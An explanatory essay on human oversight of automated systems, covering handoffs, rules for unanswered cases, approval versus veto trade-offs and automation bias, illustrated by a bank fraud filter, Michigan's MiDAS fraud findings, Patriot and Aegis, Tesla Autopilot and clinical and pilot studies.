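# Automation bias and staffing gaps in human oversight of automated systems

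## Handoffs between automated systems and people

Banks, hospitals, airlines and government offices run many automated systems on the understanding that a person checks them, whether by approving each output, correcting wrong ones or stopping the machine. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define this human oversight as a deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system, through monitoring the system and intervening when needed. They stress the word "deliberate", meaning that an organisation has to assign people to the job, train them and fit them into its structure. Much depends on the handoff, when a task, decision or warning passes from the system to a person, or back.

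Suppose a bank's fraud filter flags a £40,000 transfer at 2 a.m. The customer is buying a flat, and the seller's solicitor needs the money by 9. The filter freezes the payment and puts it in the fraud team's queue, but the last analyst went home at midnight and the next one starts at 9:30. The payment software rejects any frozen payment that nobody clears within six hours, so it rejects the transfer at 8 a.m. and the sale falls through. The bank has treated a legitimate payment as fraud, although no one there judged it to be fraudulent.

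A reviewer is anyone whose job includes checking a system's output or responding to its warnings. In this case, the reviewer is the analyst who should have looked. The response window is the time in which a person can still prevent or undo the harm. Here it ran from 2 a.m. to 9 a.m., when no analyst was at work. A no-response rule determines whether an unanswered case goes ahead, waits or lapses. The automatic refusal after six hours is one such rule.

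### What a complete handoff specifies

A complete handoff settles five things in advance:

1. who receives the case;
2. what that person sees;
3. how long they have;
4. what authority they hold;
5. what happens if they do not answer.

An undefined handoff lacks at least one of these. The bank had a rule for what to do when nobody responded, but at 2 a.m. its queue was assigned to a team that had nobody on duty.

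All five appear in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for running AI agents, which are programs that use language models to plan and carry out multi-step tasks. A policy determines which role must approve an action. The software then creates a task with a deadline and a review package that nobody can alter. The action proceeds only within the scope that the person approved, and if the deadline passes, a default written into the policy applies. Because AOS is a design, it is evidence that designers can specify a handoff completely, but not that organisations do so.

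The information shown to reviewers can determine whether they can review an action at all. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), advises organisations to keep approval requests short and state the action's risk, because reviewers may struggle to decipher long logs or raw data. It gives the example of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. When CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command to back up a database, it also explains in plain language that the command will make a compressed copy and leave the original unchanged.

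The time allowed for a person to respond must match how quickly harm can occur. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait for a human operator with the time left to undo the action without mounting cost. If the wait is longer, escalation (sending the case to a person for a decision) is too slow, however capable the operator is. The bank's six hours were unrelated to the buyer's deadline.

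Written rules may not show whether staff can override a system in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Client advisers had the formal power to override it. But some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions. The advisers also had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to step in.

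All of this assumes that the system passes the case on, but EDPS warns that a system can register high uncertainty and still continue if its designers gave it no way to stop or escalate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore proposes measuring whether the handoff triggers when it should, how long the person takes to acknowledge it, how long they take to reach competent control, what information reaches them, and what the agent does in the meantime. Measuring competent control separately is sensible because an analyst can accept a case before reading the file.

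### Automation bias, its two errors, and complacency

Even after a complete handoff, the person who receives the system's output can misjudge it. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves and to discount evidence against it. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following the system's advice when it is wrong. For example, an analyst might open the flat buyer's file, see a solicitor's letter that explains the transfer, and still refuse the payment because the filter had marked it as fraud. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not report it. For example, the filter might pass a forged invoice, and an analyst who has it on her screen might not question it.

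*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, which includes both errors. Under that definition, people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they rely on the machine's signal instead of looking for themselves.

Complacency is checking a system less often than its real error rate warrants, usually because it has worked well so far. Judging whether an analyst is complacent therefore requires knowing how often the system is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. An analyst who opens one case in fifty may be using her time well if the filter is wrong once in ten thousand cases and its mistakes do little harm.

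Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, argued that they overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated one for the operator's attention, and it affected both experts and novices. Official usage is looser. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information mixes the two in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, where it describes automation bias as over-trusting a system "that has performed reliably in the past".

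Measuring automation bias takes care, because a person who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a stricter measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in a 2012 review. The measure counts cases in which someone first judged correctly, then switched to the system's wrong output after seeing it.

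That method cannot catch omission errors, where there is no advice to switch to. Those are better studied by comparing people who have an automated aid with people who do not. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* made this comparison using the same tasks and events, and concluded that the omission errors came from having the aid rather than from a general tendency toward complacency. People with the aid also performed modestly better on the events where it made no error, and any assessment of the harm should include that gain.

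### From cockpits and refineries to AI agents

The research began in industries that automated early. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the awkward position of operators who must monitor a machine that was installed because it does the job better than they do. Human-factors researchers later identified automation bias in aviation while studying how crews used automated aids.

In refineries and chemical plants, much of the effort went into the warnings themselves. Staff at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion and fires of July 1994, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?* by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's principles now call for a defined response to every alarm and enough time to carry it out before the plant's condition worsens. The International Society of Automation describes a process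 called rationalization, in which engineers justify each alarm and document its cause, its consequence and the operator's action.

Alarms have to meet stricter requirements when a plant counts the operator's response as protection against a major accident. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* puts these alarms in a separate class, with extra documentation, training, maintenance and testing. The company has to show what the operator will do in response to them.

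*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea from aviation to its later use in clinical decision support, the software that suggests diagnoses and treatments to doctors. In public administration, the system often scores a person and an official makes the decision. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool in 2017 that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. EDPS reports that officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. It cites a 2019 term for this arrangement, "quasi-automation".

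IMDA considers automation bias a bigger concern as AI agents become more capable. One possible reason is that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this explanation plausible, but none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report on a 2025 seminar where Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg argued that many of the "new" problems in overseeing AI are old ones with a large literature. People overseeing AI agents have more actions to check, though, which may limit how much of the older research carries over. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, which makes it more important to specify what kind of checking a person is meant to do.

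### Deciding, watching and reviewing afterwards

In an approval arrangement, an analyst reviews each frozen payment, and the software releases the money only after she approves it. Writers on oversight call her a human in the loop. In a veto arrangement, a duty manager watches payments, which go through unless he stops them in time. He is a human on the loop. An auditor who reads the month's totals is too late to stop any single payment, but she may find that the filter freezes transfers from flat buyers far more often than other transfers, which an analyst working through one file at a time could easily miss. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. It draws on data from days or weeks and aims to prevent future harm, for instance by checking whether a system's decisions are fair across groups.

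One person can hold several of these roles. A radiologist may correct the AI's report on one patient and also tell the people who maintain the system about a pattern of errors.

The boundaries between the roles vary between schemes. IMDA has four levels of human involvement: a person approves every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps or failures, or only observes while the agent works, with a possible audit afterwards. In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg adds that monitoring may cover every output or only samples, and that some reviews begin only when an affected person asks for one.

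A reviewer's role on paper may differ from the role in practice. An analyst who clears four hundred payments in an hour and rejects none, for example, is a reviewer in name only. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* argues that when a reviewer's approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than its configuration or the company's policy states. It recommends that evaluators check how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice a material mistake planted in a harmless test proposal.

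### What happens with a reviewer and without one

The claim to test is that when nobody has settled who checks a handoff, by when and with what power, the outcome is usually what the software would have produced without a reviewer. The fraud filter would refuse the payment, and an agent about to delete a database would delete it.

The claim has two parts that need different evidence. The first is whether a reviewer who has the case in front of her goes along with the system. The second is what happens when no reviewer is present and the software's settings determine the outcome.

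It is disputed whether people who are present defer too much to automated systems. There is good evidence of automation bias, but people also reject sound advice. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human-AI collaboration, places automation bias at one end of a spectrum and algorithm aversion at the other. Algorithm aversion is distrust of an algorithm, which can persist even after people see evidence that it outperforms them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists reasons people may rely on a system too little, including overconfidence in their own ability and memory of the system's past errors. *Michael is better than Mehmet* considers the possibility of selective adherence, in which people follow advice that fits what they already believe. Such a reviewer would often agree with the system without deferring to it.

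Researchers also disagree about the conditions under which automation bias occurs. Most human-factors research links it to doing several tasks at once, but *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that it also occurs when people have a single task, perhaps because some outputs are hard to verify. Theory predicts that time pressure makes it worse, but experimental results are mixed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, examines the influence of users, technical design and organisations. The Polish advisers illustrate the influence of organisations, since some of them left the algorithm's categories in place because their managers told them to. This evidence does not support an unqualified claim that people defer to machines.

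When no reviewer answers, the outcome depends on the system's default setting and the staff rota, not on attitudes to machines. *SARC* points out that if unanswered cases go ahead by default, the human check has no effect whenever operators are unavailable. It requires the software to treat unanswered requests as denied, and IMDA also recommends denial by default when supervisors are unreachable. Both address agents that request permission to act, where a refusal often leaves things as they were. But the refusal harmed the flat buyer, so denial is not always the cautious choice.

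An organisation can examine this second part without a psychological experiment, by comparing its rules for what happens when no one responds with the hours its reviewers work. The remedies also differ, since training the bank's analysts to doubt the filter would not have helped the buyer when none of them was at work.

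## What happens when no one responds

A request that nobody answers still has an outcome, because some no-response rule always applies. An organisation may choose that rule deliberately, or it may have one that nobody chose, such as a timeout that a supplier set years ago or a queue that keeps cases until someone opens them. The bank in the flat purchase may never have discussed its six-hour limit.

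Escalation only postpones the problem. If the analyst does not answer within an hour, the software can page the duty manager and then the head of fraud, who may not answer either. The designers still have to decide what the software does when the last person in the chain does not reply.

### Approval and veto

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed a ten-level scale of automation, from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it without having to report back. At level five, an approval arrangement, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, a veto arrangement, the computer selects an action, tells the person in time to stop it, and goes ahead if the person does nothing. From level seven upwards, the computer acts first, so the person can respond only afterwards.

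Charles Billings, who wrote about cockpit automation for NASA in the early 1990s, made the same distinction for airline pilots. Under management by consent, the automation acts only after the pilot agrees, while under management by exception, it acts by itself and the pilot steps in if something looks wrong. Billings held that pilots must stay involved and informed to remain in command. That is harder under management by exception because a pilot can go a long time without having to agree to anything.

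If a reviewer always answers in time and would judge each case the same way under either arrangement, both stop the same actions and let the same ones through. They differ only in the cases she does not answer, so the choice between them depends on how many such cases there are and what they contain.

### Counting errors and delays

A little arithmetic makes the trade-off visible. Suppose a system proposes a stream of actions, and let

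- *e* be the share of its actions that are wrong;
- *r* be the chance that a reviewer responds in time;
- *d* be the chance that a reviewer who responds catches a wrong action;
- *f* be the chance that a reviewer who responds stops a correct action by mistake.

Under veto, a wrong action goes through unless the reviewer responds and catches it, so the share of all actions that are wrong and get through is *e*(1 − *rd*). A correct action is late only if the reviewer responds and wrongly stops it, so the share of all actions that are correct but late is (1 − *e*)*rf*.

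When actions require approval, a wrong action goes through only if the reviewer responds and misses the error, so the share of all actions that are wrong and go through is *er*(1 − *d*). A correct action goes ahead only if she responds and approves it, so the share of all actions that are correct but held up is (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*(1 − *f*)).

In a hypothetical example, a system takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 (2%) are wrong and 980 are correct. A reviewer who responds catches 60% of the wrong actions but also stops 1% of the correct ones.

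| Chance of a timely response | Arrangement | Wrong actions that go through | Correct actions held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Veto | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| 90% | Approval | 7.2 | 106.8 |
| 20% | Veto | 17.6 | 2.0 |
| 20% | Approval | 1.6 | 786.0 |

When reviewers usually respond, approval prevents two more errors than veto but delays about 98 more correct actions. When they rarely respond, only 1.6 errors get through under approval, because few actions of any kind go ahead. Only 194 of the 980 correct actions do. A manager who looked only at the error count would think that an understaffed approval desk was working very well.

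The difference between the two arrangements does not depend on *d* or *f*. Among unanswered cases, approval prevents the *e*(1 − *r*) errors that veto would allow and delays the (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*) correct actions that veto would release. At a 20% response rate, 800 cases go unanswered, 16 wrong and 784 correct. At 90%, 100 go unanswered, 2 wrong and 98 correct. At both rates, approval delays 49 correct actions for each error it prevents, so it is worth having only if a wrong action does more than 49 times as much harm as a delayed correct one. Hiring more reviewers reduces the number of unanswered cases but does not change that ratio.

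This helps explain why organisations choose veto. If a system is right most of the time, most unanswered cases are correct actions, and delaying them causes complaints and stalled work the same day. The 16 extra errors are scattered among 1,000 actions and may take months to surface, and the harm may fall on someone outside the organisation. More reviewers would help under either arrangement, but hiring them costs more than changing a setting.

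By the same ratio, veto is a poor choice for an action like deleting a company's only copy of a database, which could easily do more than 49 times the harm of waiting until morning. Denial by default, which Singapore's framework and *SARC* both recommend for AI agents, makes sense for such actions, but less so for a system that sorts customer emails into folders.

The formulas assume that unanswered cases are no more likely to be wrong than answered ones, but a fraudster who knows the bank's hours will send payments at 2 a.m. If 20% of the system's actions at that hour are wrong, the break-even ratio drops from 49 to 4. The formulas also assume that reviewers are equally careful under both arrangements, although someone who has to approve everything may read less closely. Finally, they count a ten-minute wait and an outright refusal as the same kind of delay, though the flat buyer could have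 coped with the wait.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency applied a no-response rule to accusations of fraud, and most of the accusations that its software decided later proved unsound. The agency began developing the software with private contractors in 2011 and wanted it to decide as many parts of a benefit claim as possible without staff. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) opened to claimants in October 2013. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that it cost $52 million.

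In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, available on FindLaw, a federal appeals court described how the MiDAS software made findings of fraud. The software used logic trees, which are branching sets of fixed rules. When it flagged a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Giving certain multiple-choice answers or failing to return the form led to a finding of fraud.

Steve Gray, a lawyer for claimants, told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS compared the claimant's answers with the employer's and treated any discrepancy as possible fraud by the claimant alone. The claimant then had 10 days to answer a questionnaire, he said, and if the system registered no response, it made a finding of fraud.

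Claimants then had a second deadline of 30 days to protest a finding. If they missed it, the finding became final and they owed restitution and penalties. MiDAS then mailed monthly notices, set up payment plans and started intercepting tax refunds automatically, according to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2021 ruling in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

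Under this veto arrangement, only the accused person held a veto. Bridge Michigan reports that the state later acknowledged that no person had double-checked the computer's conclusions. The veto was also weak, because a claimant who returned the questionnaire on time could still trigger a finding of fraud by ticking the wrong box.

Some claimants did not know they had anything to answer. Teddy Broe collected benefits in 2013. In July 2014 the agency ruled him ineligible, and his bill, with penalties and interest, came to more than $8,000. In April 2015 he wrote to the agency that its messages had gone to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The agency took his tax refunds the next month and at first rejected his appeal as too late. It reversed itself in November 2015 and returned the money. These facts come from the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment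 Insurance Agency* (2022), which accepted the claimants' allegations as true to decide whether they could sue.

Grant Bauserman, the lead plaintiff, did answer. The agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and he protested online before the deadline. The agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015, with the protest still undecided, the agency took his tax refund. It did not declare its findings void until 30 September, three weeks after he sued. The system was designed with automatic consequences for missing the protest deadline, but it let the agency collect without answering a protest.

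Staff who dealt with claimants could do little about it. Debra Singleton, who ran the unit that collected overpayments, testified that she had no power to stop collections. When people called her unit about a fraud finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers.

Managers had some warning. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision trees, though it is unclear from the record which director he told. In August 2015 the director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, had automatic fraud decisions switched off after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. The next month a US Labor Department official wrote to her that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system" and required a full investigation. She replied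 that her staff had found no such limit in the rules. The department formally found a violation that November.

#### What the state found on review

The agency then reviewed its decisions. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reported that 20,965 of the first 22,427 cases reviewed involved no fraud. That early figure, 93%, is still cited, but the finished review gave a lower one. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the state re-examined 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the state reversed 85% of those fraud findings. An investigator had handled the other 22,589 after the computer flagged them, and the state reversed 44% of those.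 The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

The agency said that in most reversals, people had received benefits they should not have had but had not intended to commit fraud. This is a strong argument against the no-response rule, since an unreturned questionnaire doesn't show what someone intended.

The lower reversal rate where investigators took part suggests that they helped, but the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Investigators also worked with the same flawed wage data as the computer. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement to averaging wages over a quarter. Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims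 benefits for the other nine. Averaged over 13 weeks, her wages come to $400 a week, so an investigator who accepts the average will wrongly conclude, as the computer did, that she worked while claiming.

A rough break-even calculation shows how badly the rule suited the task. If 85% of findings are unsound, holding every unanswered case is better unless a false finding of fraud does less than a fifth of the harm of a delayed true one. The 85% covers all the computer-decided cases in the review, including those of people who returned their questionnaires, so the rate for unanswered cases could be higher or lower, but it would have to be much lower to justify the rule.

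#### The court cases

Litigation went on for more than eight years. In February 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled one federal suit by agreeing to keep the practices it had adopted after ending automatic fraud decisions, according to its announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

Bauserman's case produced the main payout. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek money from the state for the due process violation he alleged, because no other adequate remedy existed. Due process is the right to fair procedure, including notice and a hearing, before the state takes someone's property. Two dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third, Justice Elizabeth Clement, objected that the majority had replaced an older test without the plaintiffs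 asking for it, and she would have denied damages under the older test. That October the state agreed to pay $20 million, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced the court's final approval in January 2024.

WXYZ reported in *3,000 Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* that 3,206 people qualified for the settlement. It repaid in full the $5,159,693 they had lost. They also shared $3 million equally, or roughly $940 each, and some received extra for hardship. Legal fees came to about $6.6 million.

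The settlement reached only a small fraction of the 49,910 people the state's review had covered, partly because of another deadline. Claimants had six months to act after the state first took their money. The class therefore included only people whose first collection came on or after 9 March 2015, six months before Bauserman sued, according to the State of Michigan (2023).

The federal *Cahoo* case concerned the legal weight of an unused chance to respond. In 2019 the appeals court let a due process claim proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS had cut off benefits and seized money without notice or a hearing. But by June 2023 only four plaintiffs remained, and the evidence showed that each had received a questionnaire and notices of the finding. Each had 30 days to protest and several further levels of appeal, and lost money only months or years later. The court held that no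 clearly established law prohibited those procedures. It therefore granted two supervisors qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages in such cases. It did not decide whether the forms themselves were constitutional.

A right to protest does little for a claimant like Broe if the notice goes to an account he no longer opens. An agency can meet a legal test by offering a response window and still learn almost nothing when nobody responds.

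### Patriot and Aegis

Michigan's agency chose its rule when it designed the software. The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis offer both arrangements, and the two services have used them differently. The systems detect incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to intercept them. CSET's comparison shows that their modes match closely. In one mode, the system identifies threats and a person has to order the engagement. In another, it fires at anything that meets set criteria unless a person halts it.

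Army guidance from 2002 made the automatic mode Patriot's default. It noted that operators have very little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. If a correct intercept is held up, the missile gets through, so a delay can do as much harm as a mistake. That is a serious argument for veto, although a window of a few seconds also leaves operators little opportunity to use it.

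Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. The automatic default does not explain every incident. CSET notes that in some of them Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified target. If the reviewer always responds but never catches an error, requiring approval lets through every wrong action, just as allowing a veto does.

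A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures, including Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. Critics also faulted the training, which relied more on rote drills than on judgement. Operators had learned to react quickly and trust the system, so requiring their approval added little protection.

The Navy relied more on people. Several qualified sailors help to identify each radar track on an Aegis ship, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe, which sends a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, might be faulty. The manual said crews should seek more information if no answer came, but if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This is also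 a no-response rule, applied when the aircraft fails to respond. It could lead a crew to fire on a civilian airliner or a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

The Navy's approach had already failed once by then. In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. The arithmetic above leaves out errors that people introduce themselves, because it counts only mistakes that the system proposes.

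A handful of incidents are too few to show which service has the safer rule, especially when the two face different threats. But the comparison shows that organisations with similar technology can choose who must act, and that neither choice works without people who can tell a correct identification from a wrong one.

### When a system only warns

The systems discussed so far could carry out the action themselves, but many systems cannot. If no one responds to a warning from one of these systems, the warning has no effect and the process being monitored continues. For example, a refinery alarm can alert an operator that a vessel is overfilling, but if the operator has to close the valve, the vessel keeps filling when the alarm goes unanswered.

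The first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot happened in 2016. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it. CSET reports that the driver was watching a film and ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky, and the car hit the trailer. Autopilot had kept driving without his input, as it would under a veto arrangement, and the alerts had no effect because they relied on him to act.

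Designers can strengthen a warning by adding a consequence for not responding. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update after US regulators examined crashes involving Autopilot. The update made alerts more prominent and suspended drivers from using the steering feature if they repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention. Regulators opened a new investigation in April 2024 that covered the update, and CSET considered the update's effect still unclear.

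So when a system only warns, what happens if no one responds depends on what the monitored process does next. A bank could set its fraud filter to flag each suspicious payment without freezing it. The flat buyer's money would then have arrived by 9 a.m., but fraudulent payments would have gone through too.

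## Accepting wrong advice from a system

A reviewer who answers in time may still approve a wrong output. The comparison of approval and veto above assumed, hypothetically, that she catches 60% of the wrong actions she looks at (*d*) and mistakenly stops 1% of the correct ones (*f*). Real rates depend heavily on who the reviewer is and what she is judging.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured both. They gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short written cases each, with an AI recommendation to accept or reject. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong ones and rejected 16% of the correct ones, so *d* was 50% and *f* was 16%. (The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, which raises both figures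 slightly.)

Participants decided correctly 66% of the time. Accepting all of the AI's advice would have been correct 48% of the time, so they could partly tell good advice from bad. They still accepted half of the wrong advice, even though they earned points for correct decisions and learned after each case whether the AI had been correct.

### How a wrong output becomes a wrong decision

A system's output often reaches the reviewer before she has formed a view of her own, and it pulls her judgement towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring. When the advice and the judgement are both numbers, a simple formula describes it:

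*F* = (1 − *w*)*I* + *wA*

Here *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice, *F* is her final answer and *w* is the weight she gives the advice, from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she adopts it. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, people on average move about 30% of the way towards outside advice, though moving 50% of the way would generally be rational if the advice is well meant and independent of their own estimate.

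In that study, 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI program's estimate on the screen. In their final answers, they gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the program's. With a ten-second countdown running, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The program's estimate influenced them less on images where it was further from the truth than their own, but it still influenced them.

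Anchoring can produce a wrong decision even if nobody accepts the advice outright. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Suppose a pathologist would correctly estimate 20% on her own, but the program estimates 35%. If she weighs the two equally, which is often a sensible way to use a second opinion, she reports 27.5% and the sample goes for sequencing. The test may then miss a mutation that is there, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

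Checking the output also takes effort. The bank's analyst can agree with the fraud filter in one click, but to disagree she has to open the file, read the solicitor's letter and perhaps phone someone. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated computer system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3%, compared with no decision support. Students made the commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

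Advice can even change what evidence people see. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an imaginary disease, one at a time. An AI label marked half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

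The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Yet the physicians treated 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. At those rates, about 65% of the "high" group and 48% of the "low" group would recover, so the labels would seem right even though the difference came entirely from the prescribing. To notice this, a physician had to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but physicians typically left only about three of their 30 "high" patients untreated.

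Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both groups. They gave 69.5 for "high" patients and 51 for "low" ones, so the label mainly made them overrate the drug for patients it predicted would benefit. The "low" patients were the ones harmed, because they missed a treatment that worked just as well for them.

In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so its true effectiveness was 0. The 118 physicians gave it to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 respectively. The label explains the gap of about 20 points between the two sets of patients. It may not explain why physicians thought the drug worked at all, since people readily credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway. No physicians did the task without labels for comparison.

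It was reasonable for the physicians to follow the labels at the start, because they had nothing else to go on. It is worrying that they changed their minds so little after 60 outcomes. However, they did not know whether anyone had validated the AI, and Vinas and colleagues point out that most physicians are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. A real patient also has a history and test results that might contradict a label sooner.

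### Pilots and the wrong engine

Psychologists first measured these errors in flight simulators. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots complied, even though cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so the automated advice accounts for 50 of the 75 percentage points.

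Mosier, Linda Skitka, Mark Burdick and others later studied both kinds of error in highly automated cockpits. In their 1998 study, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than less experienced ones. Long practice with a reliable system may teach pilots to assume that nothing is wrong when it gives no alert.

Skitka and her colleagues also studied the question in the laboratory in the late 1990s. From the comparison in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, they attributed omission errors, in which people missed something, to having the aid. People who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to make commission errors, in which they followed a recommendation that contradicted the information in front of them. When the researchers returned to the question in 2000, with information that took more work to find, that belief was only weakly related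 to commission errors.

### Mental shortcuts or excess trust

Those two results bear on a disagreement about why people accept wrong advice. Skitka and her colleagues favoured the explanation in Mosier's definition, that people take a mental shortcut to save effort, which they can do without thinking the machine is especially good. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* instead attributed the problem to excess trust in the system.

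A person who accepts wrong advice only to save effort should change her mind when she sees contrary evidence, while someone who trusts the system too much may read the evidence and still follow the system's advice. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first pattern weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. Both terms apply only when the evidence is within practical reach, so they would not call an analyst biased for approving a wrong output if her workload left no time to open the file.

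The clearest support for excess trust as an explanation comes from a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues. Players judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate, and then received advice. Among players who thought their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged cooperation. Advice labelled as coming from an expert made no significant difference. These players had already weighed the evidence, so a wish to save effort is a poor explanation for why they followed the AI-labelled advice.

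People can still trust a system after learning of its mistakes. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) told participants that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Explaining why the aid might err nevertheless increased their trust in it.

Excess trust explains other results less well. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable were no more influenced by its labels than those who rated it lower. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, clinicians trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than correct ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. These figures are averages, so they do not prove that any clinician accepted advice they distrusted, but they suggest that lowering trust may not be enough to make people reject bad advice.

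Skitka's two findings suggest that both explanations hold, with trust mattering more when the contrary evidence is already on the screen, and effort and attention mattering more when finding it takes work. If the bank showed the solicitor's letter beside the fraud flag, that would help an analyst who never opens the file, but it would do little for one who reads the letter and believes the filter anyway.

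A serious objection to calling the second analyst biased is that, if the filter is usually better than she is, deferring to it when she is unsure may be rational. Jovchevski and colleagues reply with the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, though he isn't confident. An AI system rates the applicant as high risk. He knows its training data contained few people with incomes like hers, but he defers to it because of its good general record.

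He does seem biased, because he ignores a known weakness that applies to this case. Most experiments cannot show such bias, because participants know little about where the system is weak. A participant who switches from a right answer to a wrong one has made a mistake, but whether the switch was unreasonable depends on how often switching to the system's answer leads to the right one.

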